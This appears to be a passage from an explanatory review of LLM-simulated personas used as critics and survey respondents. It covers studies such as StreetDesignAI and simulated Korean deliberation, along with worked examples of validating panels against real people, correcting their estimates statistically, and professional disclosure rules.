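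The third system, *StreetDesignAI* (Wang, Nader and colleagues, 2026), is a tool for people who design cycle lanes. The designer picks a real street, and the tool loads a photograph and map data. Four simulated cyclists rate the street for safety and comfort from 1 to 10 and list their concerns. The cyclists range from "Strong & Fearless", who rides every day and cares most about speed, to "No Way, No How", who doesn't cycle because it seems too dangerous. A simulated driver adds advantages and disadvantages. The designer can then widen the lane, paint it green or add bollards, and the tool draws the new street and collects new ratings.

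StreetDesignAI shows each persona's scores side by side instead of averaging them, and lets the personas discuss which design they prefer. A designer can see, for example, that physical barriers please a nervous cyclist but hardly affect someone who refuses to ride.

These critics are better grounded than personas given only a label, because the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on about 12,400 ratings of streets by 427 cyclists. However, they did not formally compare the trained model's ratings with real cyclists' ratings of the same streets. Instead, they read the model's answers and judged that training had made them more specific and more in character. Because the raters were cyclists, it is also unclear how well the data represent people who never cycle.

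Wang, Nader and colleagues then had 26 transportation professionals, researchers and students use both StreetDesignAI and ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants gave StreetDesignAI 4.04 for showing them perspectives they hadn't considered, compared with 3.46 for ChatGPT. They also rated its personas somewhat more authentic, but that difference could be due to chance. The participants weren't ideal judges of authenticity. In earlier interviews with 12 of them, most said they were regular or experienced cyclists and found it hard to imagine how less confident cyclists feel. The study shows that designers found the critics useful, but they would also find inaccurate critics useful if the criticism was interesting.

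### Critics who can read every chart

A critic can notice that something is confusing only if it confuses them or they know whom it would confuse. Panda (2026) tested this in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation* with a standard 53-question quiz about charts, which researchers had first validated with 191 people. Claude 4.6 Sonnet answered each question ten times as a person with low, medium or high skill at reading charts, and ten times without a persona. Panda described the low-skill persona in the prompt as someone who rarely sees charts, struggles with most types and doesn't know terms like "correlation".

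| Correct answers, % | Chart shown as an image | Chart described in text |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill persona | 75 | 98 |
| Medium-skill persona | 73 | 97 |
| High-skill persona | 75 | 97 |
| No persona | 69 | 97 |
| People in the original study | 65 | |

The persona meant to struggle with charts did as well as the high-skill persona and better than the average person. On stacked bar charts, it answered 91% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the high-skill persona and 50% for people.

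The overall scores could hide useful differences. If the personas were faithful, the gap between the high-skill and low-skill personas would be widest on the questions that best separate good chart readers from poor ones, which the original study had measured. The correlation was −0.08 with images and −0.15 with text, so there was no such pattern. The result for images is more informative, because with text the personas made so few mistakes that there was hardly any gap to measure. The spread of answers was also closest to people's when the model had no persona.

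Personas did better at judging how attractive charts are. They ranked three images in the same order as people did, whereas the model without a persona preferred the image that people ranked second. Three images are too few to prove much, though. Every persona also rated every image 0.6 to 1.4 points higher than people did on a seven-point scale, so personas used as critics will let weak designs through.

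Panda tested the answers of only one model and did not test its comments. If a model reads a stacked bar chart correctly, its output may still include a warning, when prompted, that many people misread the chart. But a designer can't treat a correct answer from a low-skill persona as a sign that real people will understand the chart. Panda lists "devil's advocate" criticism from several simulated perspectives among uses whose value is still uncertain.

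### Korean personas before a debate

Weighing one concern against another is closer to what surveys measure. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighing in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using 640 personas of South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Each persona had a written profile and chose between two positions on each of eight national survey questions about the environment and the low birth rate. The table shows the percentage choosing the first position when GPT-6-sol played the personas.

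| Position | Real people | Full profile | Demographic facts only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before growth | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Stronger penalties before voluntary efforts | 54 | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Adapt to climate change before expanding renewables | 70 | 97 | 89 | 1 |
| Renewable technology before recycling technology | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 |
| Flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
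| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 58 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Tax benefits before cash support | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
| Easier home loans before reserved housing | 53 | 98 | 97 | 49 |
| Average error in points | | 31 | 30 | 41 |

Demographic facts reduced the average error by 11 points, and the longer profile didn't reduce it further. But guessing 50% for every question would have been off by only 9 points on average. Real Koreans were fairly evenly divided on most of these questions, while the personas were close to unanimous on several. Someone who used this panel to choose between tax benefits and cash would think that the public clearly preferred one.

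Within demographic groups, the average gap between personas and real people was 29 points. Jang and colleagues also checked whether the personas showed which of two groups favoured a position more. In 110 such comparisons, the personas matched the direction in the real survey 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties, which is no better than chance. When the real groups differed by more than 5 points, the personas reversed the direction 19 times and matched it 14 times. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely of any age group to prefer stronger penalties (32%), but real people of that age were slightly more likely than people under 30 to prefer them.

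The real respondents had ranked their choices from longer lists of options, and the researchers converted these rankings into choices between two options. The conversion doesn't explain the errors, because they were about as large when the personas answered the original questionnaire. The other five models had similar problems, with gaps of 23 to 31 points. None of the six models got the direction right in more than half of the comparisons.

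Doudkin's simulated respondents were fairly good at predicting which groups would be above or below average, so models don't always fail at this. The results may differ because people write less about how Koreans of different ages view parental leave than about more familiar divisions. If a simulation shows older residents objecting most to a plan, a developer can't assume that they really do.

### What happened when the personas debated

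Many systems have critics respond to one another, in the hope that discussion will produce better objections. Jang and colleagues put the personas in groups of six, three on each side of a question. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything the others had said. After every round, the researchers asked each one privately which side it was on.

The transcripts had many features of a good discussion. The personas engaged with one another more in each round, they nearly doubled the number of different reasons they gave, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. On six of seven questions, an even split turned into a clear majority.

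The researchers then repeated the debates, with each persona speaking for three rounds but seeing only its own earlier contributions. The final split was nearly the same as before in five of the six models. With GPT-6-sol, hearing the others changed the split by an average of about a third of one member per group, mostly on the question about penalties. By contrast, giving each persona a one-line reminder of its starting position sharply reduced the number that changed sides. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from the model responding to its own earlier output, and a persona that appears to have been persuaded by others may have changed sides without their influence.

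Jang and colleagues compared another set of personas with a real debate. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 personas from the records of people who had answered the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

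| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57 | 29–89 |
| After reading both sides' arguments | 59 | 34–63 |
| After discussion | 59 | 31–49 |
| After three rounds of speaking alone | | 28–49 |

The real panel's views hardly changed during its discussion, and it recommended resuming construction. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping it, even though every model gave the real outcome correctly when asked directly. Oddly, the same counter-argument changed fewer personas' minds when the prompt attributed it to another participant than when it had no source. When the prompt presented it as the persona's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of personas switched sides.

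More encouragingly, when two groups of real people differed by more than 5 points before the debate, the models usually identified which group was more in favour. Including each person's party in the personas may have helped. The real session also lasted three days, with experts and moderators, so a few short rounds of text were unlikely to reproduce it fully. Even so, a developer whose simulated critics come to agree after a discussion should run the same critics separately before crediting the discussion for the agreement.

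### Personas that differ strongly

Persona critics can also judge what AI systems produce. In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 rates explanations of another model's predictions, such as a list of the factors behind a prediction that a customer would cancel a service. It takes on four personas: a software developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user with no technical background. As each persona, it gives every explanation eight ratings from 1 to 7, for qualities such as simplicity and clarity.

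Unlike the chart-reading personas, these four differed a great deal. The persona accounted for 71% of the variation in simplicity ratings and 60% in clarity ratings. On average, the developer rated explanations 1.84 points higher for simplicity than the end user did.

The prompt for the end user describes someone with no technical background who wants "a clear, simple explanation", so the model is following its instructions when it gives technical material a low score for simplicity. The differences between personas are therefore not proof that they capture what different people need. Real end users might agree with the developer more than the simulated ones do, or find different explanations difficult. A persona effect measures how far apart the simulated groups are, but the personas are faithful only if the real groups differ in the same direction, by about the same amount and over the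 same things.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared their personas' ratings with those of 48 participants, who rated six explanations of two models' predictions about the same customer. For four of the explanations, they averaged the ratings over all participants and the language model's ratings over all four personas, and found a correlation of 0.69 between the averages. This is decent evidence that the language model's average ratings resemble people's, but it can't show how well each persona represents its group, because averaging removes the differences between personas.

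The researchers also had two other models rate the same explanations in the same roles. GPT-5.4's simplicity ratings correlated at 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.7's but only 0.09 with Mistral Small 4's. Since most of the variation in GPT-5.4's ratings came from the persona, Mistral can't have distinguished the four roles in the same way. The models' ratings of what end users find simple differ, and only real end users could show which ratings are right.

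The most confident simulated cyclists gave streets an average of 6.9 out of 10, and the most fearful one gave 3.0. This gap measures how differently the model plays characters whose prompts call them fearless or afraid. Wang, Nader and colleagues say it quantifies the conflict that designers have to deal with, but showing that would require ratings from real people of each type.

### How a common complaint comes to look like a minority one

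Exaggerated differences between groups do the most harm when someone adds up the objections. Suppose a school district proposes to start lessons an hour earlier. Of its 1,000 parents, 700 drive their children to school and 300 rely on the bus. In reality, 35% of the drivers and 55% of the bus families object, or 410 parents in all. The district asks a simulated panel with the same mix of parents, and 5% of the drivers and 95% of the bus families object. Applied to the district's 1,000 parents, the simulation gives a total of only 320 objections.

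| | Real parents | Simulated parents |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who object | 245 | 35 |
| Bus families who object | 165 | 285 |
| Everyone who objects | 410 (41%) | 320 (32%) |
| Drivers' share of those who object | 60% | 11% |

The total is off by 9 points, less than the average error of Pew's digital twins, so a district that checked only the total might well be satisfied with its panel. It would miss that most of the real objectors are drivers, while nearly all the simulated ones rely on the bus. The panel therefore makes a complaint shared across the whole district look specific to a minority.

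The district would probably respond to the wrong problem. It could add a later bus that satisfied every bus family and expect only 35 objectors to remain, but 245 drivers would still object, perhaps because the new time clashes with their work shifts. The bus families would lose out too, since other parents might see them as the only people blocking the plan.

Better sampling of personas wouldn't have prevented this, because the panel already had the right number of parents from each group. Looking for a strong persona effect wouldn't have prevented it either. If we split the variance as before, a parent's group explains about 78% of the variation in the simulated objections but only 3% in the real ones. These invented rates are more extreme than most that researchers have measured, but smaller exaggerations distort the result in the same direction.

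### People who approve of their own simulation

One response to such errors is to let people help build the personas that represent them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the United Kingdom. Each agent was meant to express one person's preferences about home energy use, such as how to charge an electric car or whether to accept power interruptions.

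GPT-5 used a long survey to write a description of each participant. In an interview of about an hour, the participant corrected the description, tested the agent's answers and refined it. Later, the participant and the agent separately answered the same questions about five new scenarios.

Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some thought it expressed their preferences better than they could. But the separate answers showed only mixed agreement between the agents and their owners. The agents were also more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people.

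Fell argues that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine". People recognise themselves in a description they have corrected, and this may lead them to trust answers they haven't checked. Many people also have no settled views on energy. A participant who reads a confident answer about charging a car may adopt it, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent has represented a preference or created one.

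The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the study was small and had no comparison group of people whose agents were built without their help. It therefore can't show how much of the trust came from taking part. But the risk matters for any panel that relies on the approval of the people it simulates. If twelve people each accept an agent that is slightly more certain than they are, the panel can lose its undecided members without anyone noticing. A developer who wants members of a group to check a persona should collect the members' own answers before showing them the persona's.

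### Listing objections and counting support

Jang and colleagues distinguish between simulating a population and simulating a debate to bring up arguments. This distinction matters more for persona critics than any choice of model or prompt, because the two uses need different kinds of accuracy.

Planners can judge a listed objection on its merits. If a persona says that the last bus leaves before the homework club ends, the school can check the timetable. It doesn't matter how many personas raised the objection or whether they were convincing as parents. Checking a false objection takes some time, and an exaggerated one may still point to a real problem.

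Asking more personas also makes a list more complete, even when the panel is badly distorted. In the example of the earlier school day, the district would need to ask 7 real drivers for a 95% chance of hearing at least one objection. It would need 59 simulated drivers, because only 5% of them object, but running that many still takes little compute. Extra personas don't help the district estimate the share of drivers who object, since 5,000 simulated drivers would object at the same wrong rate as 50.

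This works only if the model can produce the objection. Nobody has shown that persona critics cover most of what a group would say, and Jang and colleagues couldn't test whether they do because their surveys recorded opinions without reasons. In the study of federal rules, personas found more of the real objections mostly because they wrote more claims, so a developer should compare a panel's list with an equally long one from the same model without personas.

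A simulated panel's failure to object is weak evidence that the real group would have no objections. The low-skill persona answered 98% of the questions about charts described in text, so we couldn't infer from its lack of complaints that readers who struggle would have none. Some objections that a panel does raise are also hard to check by looking at the plan, such as a simulated blind parent's account of finding the school entrance.

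People can easily go from listing simulated critics' objections to counting them. One designer who used StreetDesignAI planned to look for the cheapest street that scored above 7 with three of the simulated cyclists. That plan treats the scores as measurements of real cyclists, though nobody has shown that they are. Ranking complaints by how many personas raised them, or rewriting only to address objections most critics share, likewise treats the counts as measurements of real people.

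A simple precaution is to merge duplicate objections and delete the tallies before anyone reads the list. The people responsible for the plan can then judge each objection by its content, fix the problems they can confirm, and ask real parents about the rest to find out how many share them.

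## Testing and correcting a simulated panel with real people

Some decisions depend on how many people object, so a school board can't always throw the tallies away. If it keeps them, it has to test its panel against real people, and it can use the same people's answers to correct the panel's numbers. The cheapest steps should come first:

1. Write down what the panel is for and how large an error the decision can tolerate in each group.
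2. Run checks that need few or no human answers, and stop if the panel fails them.
3. Give a fresh sample of real people the same task and compare the answers group by group.
4. Correct the panel's numbers with the real answers, or drop the panel.
5. Repeat the tests when the model, the prompt or the subject changes.

### Setting the limit in advance

Suppose the board will drop its plan for an earlier school day if half the bus families object, and it expects about 40% will. An error of 10 points could change the decision, so the panel's estimate for bus families has to be accurate to within 10 points. If the board only wanted a list of possible problems, it would instead limit how many of the real parents' objections the panel could miss.

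*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), advises researchers to set acceptable levels of performance before they use a tool. Someone who sees the result first can easily find reasons to accept a 12-point error. The task force also warns against assuming that success at one task carries over to another, so a panel that did well on a plan for school lunches still needs a test on the timetable.

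### Checks that need few people

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, designed two checks for organisations that haven't yet paid for a large survey. They tested the checks on a content moderation task in which men and women rate, on a six-point scale, how much a claim could harm specific groups. Their dataset, TopicMisinfo, has 160 claims, some on topics that divide men and women, such as abortion, and some on topics that don't. A few are plainly harmless, such as the claim that a circle is round. A small survey supplied about 1,600 human ratings.

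The check for logical consistency needs no human answers. Suppose simulated mothers rate a plan 2 on average and simulated fathers rate it 4. When the same model answers for parents in general, the average must fall between 2 and 4 to be consistent, because any mixture of these mothers and fathers would have an average in that range.

A stricter version requires the same mixture of subgroups every time. For example, simulated mothers might rate two plans 2 each and simulated fathers rate them 4 each, while simulated parents in general rate one plan 3 and the other 3.8. The first rating implies that half the parents are mothers and the second implies that a tenth are, so the "parents" are a different population for each plan.

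Neumann and colleagues applied both versions to four divisive topics, using several models and four ways of asking for the average opinion. Only 12 of the 96 combinations met the standard that the average fall between the two groups on at least 80% of the claims. A single mixture could explain the results in 19 combinations.

These failures don't show what is wrong with a model. If a model rates claims in practically the same way as a man, as a woman and as an average person, the order of the three ratings is random. The average person's rating would fall in the middle only about a third of the time, so the model would fail the consistency check because it simulates no difference between men and women.

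The other check compares the simulated groups with what people who know the subject expect, which is that men and women will agree about harmless claims and disagree about abortion. The table shows how much higher the simulated women's ratings were than the simulated men's, and asterisks mark statistically significant gaps. The row for real people is calculated from the paper's results.

| | Abortion claims | Harmless claims |
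|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 3.42* | 0.45* |
| Mistral Large | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43* | 0.12* |
| Llama 3 | 0.13* | −0.29* |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11* |

Neumann and colleagues tested nine models. To pass the full assessment, a model had to show a significant gap on abortion and no significant gap on the harmless claims. None of the models met both conditions.

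Statistical significance is a poor test, though. Llama 3 passed on abortion with a gap of 0.13, while Mistral failed even though its gap of 0.53 was closer to the real one. GPT-4.1 failed on the harmless claims because of a difference too small to matter. A developer would do better to set thresholds for the gap, such as less than 0.25 on harmless claims and more than 1 on abortion, though all nine models would fail that test too.

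Fixing one fault can make another worse. When GPT-3.5 was trained on human ratings of 40 claims, it passed every check against expectations and human ratings for the remaining claims. But it scored 19% on the basic consistency check, compared with 44% for persona prompts alone.

The same idea works for persona critics. A developer can show the panel one change that nobody should mind, such as replacing a broken light in a corridor, and another known to divide parents. If the simulated Hispanic parents connect the light with their heritage, the developer has found a caricature without asking any real people.

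Passing these checks is only weak evidence that the simulated answers are accurate. If simulated mothers, fathers and parents in general all rated a plan two points too high, the average would still lie between the two groups and the gap between mothers and fathers would still be right. The error would show up only when the ratings were compared with real parents' answers.

### A fresh sample on the actual task

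The real people should read the same draft and answer the same questions as the panel, before they see anything the panel wrote. They also need to write the answers themselves. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* reports that researchers estimated 33% to 46% of workers on a crowdsourcing site had used a language model to complete a task. A panel could match such a sample because a language model wrote both sets of answers. Interviewing people in person or by phone makes them less likely to use one.

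A small sample can also make a panel look better than it is. Suppose 50 bus families answer and 40% object, while the panel predicted 45%. The 5-point gap is within the board's limit of 10, but with only 50 people, the true share could easily be anywhere from 26% to 54%, so the panel could be off by as much as 19 points. The panel should pass only if every share in that range is within 10 points of its prediction. Even a perfect panel would need about 100 people per group to pass with a limit of 10 points, and nearly 400 with a limit of 5.

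A board that has asked 400 bus families a question already knows their opinion to within 5 points, so testing the panel on that question is useful only if the panel then answers other questions that nobody has put to real people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this approach "validate-then-simulate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. They argue that it can't support firm conclusions, because accuracy on the tested questions doesn't rule out systematic errors on the others.

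One study used language models to repeat 156 experiments. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result in a simulation would be almost no evidence that the effect exists. A test therefore needs questions where real people showed no difference as well as questions where they did.

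Testing a list of objections takes fewer people. With 30 people per group, an objection that one person in ten would raise has a 96% chance of coming up at least once. The board can then count how many of the real people's objections the simulated panel also listed. People should do at least some of the matching between the two lists, because language models tend to favour text written by other language models, as Rothschild and colleagues point out.

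### Correcting the numbers with real answers

A panel that fails the test may still contain some information. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for extracting it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the formula for an average:

corrected estimate = average of all the twins + average of (person's answer − twin's answer).

The first part comes from many digital twins. The second comes from a small sample of people who have a twin and also answered the question themselves.

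Suppose a city wants to know whether parents approve of merging two schools. It creates digital twins of 10,000 parents, and 46% of them approve. It then asks another 200 randomly chosen parents and creates their twins too. Of these parents, 34% approve, compared with 46% of their twins. Each parent's answer matches the twin's in 80% of cases, which gives these numbers:

| | Twin approves | Twin disapproves | Total |
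|---|---|---|---|
| Parent approves | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Parent disapproves | 32 | 100 | 132 |
| Total | 92 | 108 | 200 |

The corrected estimate is 46% + (34% − 46%) = 34%.

The corrected estimate equals the approval rate among the 200 parents, because their twins and the 10,000 twins approved at the same rate. If 49% of the 10,000 twins had approved, the corrected estimate would be 37%. The difference between the two sets of twins would suggest that the sample of 200 happened to include slightly too few parents of the kind who approve.

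The method's benefit is a smaller margin of error. The variance of the corrected estimate is

Var(twin) / 10,000 + Var(person − twin) / 200.

The twins' variance is 0.46 × 0.54 = 0.2484. The difference between person and twin is 1 for 8 people, −1 for 32 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.1856. Dividing each variance by its sample size and adding the results gives 0.000025 + 0.000928 = 0.000953.

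For the 200 parents alone, the variance would be 0.34 × 0.66 / 200 = 0.001122. To reach 0.000953 without twins, the city would have to ask about 235 parents, a number called the effective sample size. The 10,000 twins therefore save the city about 35 interviews.

The city can do better by relying on the twins only partly:

estimate = average of the people + w × (average of the 10,000 twins − average of the 200 twins).

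Setting w to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the twins. The best value is roughly the covariance between people's and twins' answers divided by the variance of the twins' answers. The covariance here is 60/200 − 0.34 × 0.46 = 0.1436. Dividing it by the twins' variance and making a small adjustment for the number of twins gives a w of 0.57. The estimate's variance falls to 0.000715, equivalent to a sample of about 314 people. An unlimited number of twins would raise this only to 317, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 people.

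Real digital twins are much less useful than the invented ones in this example, whose answers have a correlation of 0.61 with people's. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the average correlation was 0.20. At that level, the best weighting would make a survey of 200 people only as precise as a survey of about 208 people without twins. The original formula would make it as precise as a survey of 125, assuming that twins' answers vary as much as people's, so a city using that formula would do better to ignore its twins.

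Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, one about social attitudes and one about health. Conventional statistical models trained on survey data increased the effective sample size by about 7% to 12% when estimating averages. Language models also increased it, but by less. The gains were generally larger for health than for opinions.

The saving also varies between questions. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys that have both human and simulated answers to predict which new questions a model will handle badly. The organisers can then put those questions to more people.

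None of this fixes a poor sample of real people. If only parents with strong feelings about the merger reply, the correction will shift the twins' answers towards those parents' opinions.

### Why each group needs its own correction

Applying the same correction to every group can make some groups' figures worse. In the example of the earlier school day, 41% of real parents objected, compared with 32% of simulated ones, so the overall correction is +9 percentage points. The table shows what happens when the board adds 9 points to both groups' simulated figures.

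| Share who object, % | Real | Simulated | After overall correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 35 | 5 | 14 |
| Bus families | 55 | 95 | 104 |

The correct adjustments are +30 points for drivers and −40 for bus families. To find them, the board needs to survey enough real people in each group. A random sample of 200 parents would contain about 60 bus families, too few to bring the margin of error for that group below about 13 points. The board should survey extra bus families, then weight the groups by their real size when it calculates the total.

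The twins can't save many interviews here, because the simulated members of each group are almost unanimous. Even if the few dissenting twins agreed with their real counterparts as often as possible, the effective sample would grow by at most 7% for bus families and 11% for drivers. Flattening therefore reduces the benefit of the correction as well as the accuracy of the uncorrected panel.

The board can't correct written criticism by adjusting an average. It could ask readers to record which comments mention the cost of childcare, then use real parents' comments to correct the share that do. That would improve the count, but the personas' comments would still contain the same stereotypes and invented reasons. The board can correct those reasons only by asking people for their real ones. If no persona mentions childcare, both the corrected share and any explanation of why the cost matters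 to parents come entirely from the real parents.

### When the model changes

A test result applies to one version of a model. Companies can change a model without telling its users, so Rothschild and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of material through the model at regular intervals. A board could keep 20 old questions, with the exact prompts and the real parents' answers, and rerun them. If the panel's answers shift more than they normally do between runs, something in the system has changed, and the old corrections no longer apply.

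Passing this repeat test doesn't show that the panel is still accurate, because parents may have changed their minds while the model stayed the same. The developer needs to ask real parents the fixed questions again from time to time, and should keep the questions off the internet so that later models can't memorise them.

### Replacing people or supplementing them

Researchers disagree about whether a panel that passes its tests should ever answer on people's behalf. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues defend the ambitious aim of producing "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. They treat how to achieve this as an empirical question and discuss separately whether anyone should. On this view, the errors of current panels are a reason to improve them.

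Lin argues in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* that engineering can fix only some of the problems. The six fallacies are:

- equating the prediction of text with human intelligence
- treating a language model as the average human
- taking a match with human answers for an explanation of them
- attributing human qualities to AI systems
- treating an identity as if it had a fixed essence
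- substituting a model's output for evidence from people.

Some of these fallacies matter more to psychologists than to a school board. A board that wants to know how many parents object doesn't need the model to reach its answer the way a parent would. But it does need evidence about parents, so the last fallacy affects it directly. A simulated percentage is a prediction, and the board can't tell whether it's accurate without answers from real parents.

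According to Scientific American, a team led by William Agnew reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that replace people with language models or propose to. Their makers usually promise faster and cheaper research, less risk to participants and more diversity. Agnew and colleagues conclude that the practice conflicts with the values of representing, including and understanding the people under study. More accurate models might represent people better but still wouldn't include them in the research, a problem close to the objection to speaking for others.

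The two sides also disagree about groups that are hard to reach. Hullman and colleagues note that some supporters want to simulate small minorities and elites because they are hard to survey, but developers also have the fewest real answers from these groups to test against. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that the more expensive a group is to survey, the less accurate its simulation will be. Bang and colleagues, who developed one of the better methods for building personas, caution against replacing surveys with simulated samples, especially for groups that are under-represented in the training data.

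Simulations would also gradually lose their source of information if they fully replaced surveys. Jane Frost, who runs the Market Research Society, points out in Research Live's *Preview of 2026* that a model can predict a group's opinion only because someone has asked that group something similar before.

Other papers propose conditions for using simulations. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that simulations should be limited to claims that current models can reliably support, because the models have difficulty producing varied populations. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to political parties that want to simulate focus groups. Their decision matrix covers the purpose of the exercise, the risk of acting on the result and how closely the simulation is based on real voters.

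Novelli explains the matrix in an interview with Karpas (2026) in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*. A party shouldn't use simulated voters to learn how people make sense of politics, because a simulation lacks the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion. It also shouldn't use them to decide whether to enter an alliance, because a mistake would have serious consequences.

The matrix is useful because it rules out some uses no matter how accurate the model is. Its third condition is harder to apply. Novelli places personas that a chatbot invents at the weak end of the scale and digital twins at the accurate end, but in several studies the twins were only slightly better than simpler methods, so a party would still have to test its own simulation.

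### What professional bodies require

Survey organisations have begun to write rules for simulated respondents. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), amended in June, states that only human beings are research participants. Researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for AI-generated data. If a study mixes real and simulated respondents, its description has to make clear that not all of them were human. Researchers also have to disclose how they generated the simulated answers, how many real people responded, and at which steps a person checked the AI's work.

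A school that followed these rules might publish a note like this, which is an invented illustration:

> In March we asked 200 randomly chosen parents about the merger. We also used an AI model to predict the answers of 10,000 other parents, based on school records. Those predictions are not parents' opinions. We compared them with the 200 real answers and corrected them before calculating the result.

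The International Chamber of Commerce and Esomar, an association for market researchers, revised their joint code in September 2025. According to ICC (2025), the new edition includes articles on the responsible use of AI and stricter requirements to disclose methods, data sources and limitations. Researchers remain responsible for the work whatever technology they use. Esomar's members must follow the code.

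Disclosure lets readers judge a result, but it doesn't make the result accurate. The AAPOR task force's report goes further than the code on that point. The task force rates simulated responses as the riskiest of the main uses of AI it considers, and sees the greatest danger in samples with no real people. It prefers the term "synthetic responses" to "synthetic samples" because generating answers isn't sampling.

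### Uses that each side would accept

Many of the critics accept simulation as preparation for research with real people. Rothschild and colleagues find it reasonable to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents for ambiguous wording or questions in the wrong order. Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher interviewed by Scientific American, would allow some preliminary testing if researchers set the simulated data aside once the real study begins. Lin accepts role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computer modelling, provided researchers validate the output against human data. Novelli would let a party use simulated voters for internal brainstorming.

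Hullman and colleagues also support using simulations to choose which ideas to test on people. For firm conclusions, they prefer to correct simulated answers statistically using real ones, and Wei and Zhu recommend the same for surveys. Anthis and colleagues would go further and use simulated data on its own wherever it proves accurate enough. Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics is wary of replacing real participants at all, and considers it especially risky for sensitive subjects such as suicide, where a wrong answer could affect treatment.

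Few of these researchers would object if the school board used simulated parents to find out that the last bus leaves too early, then checked the timetable and consulted real parents. Most would also accept an estimate corrected with answers from 200 real parents, if the board explained how it got the number. They would disagree about whether the board could skip those 200 parents the next time because the panel had been right before.
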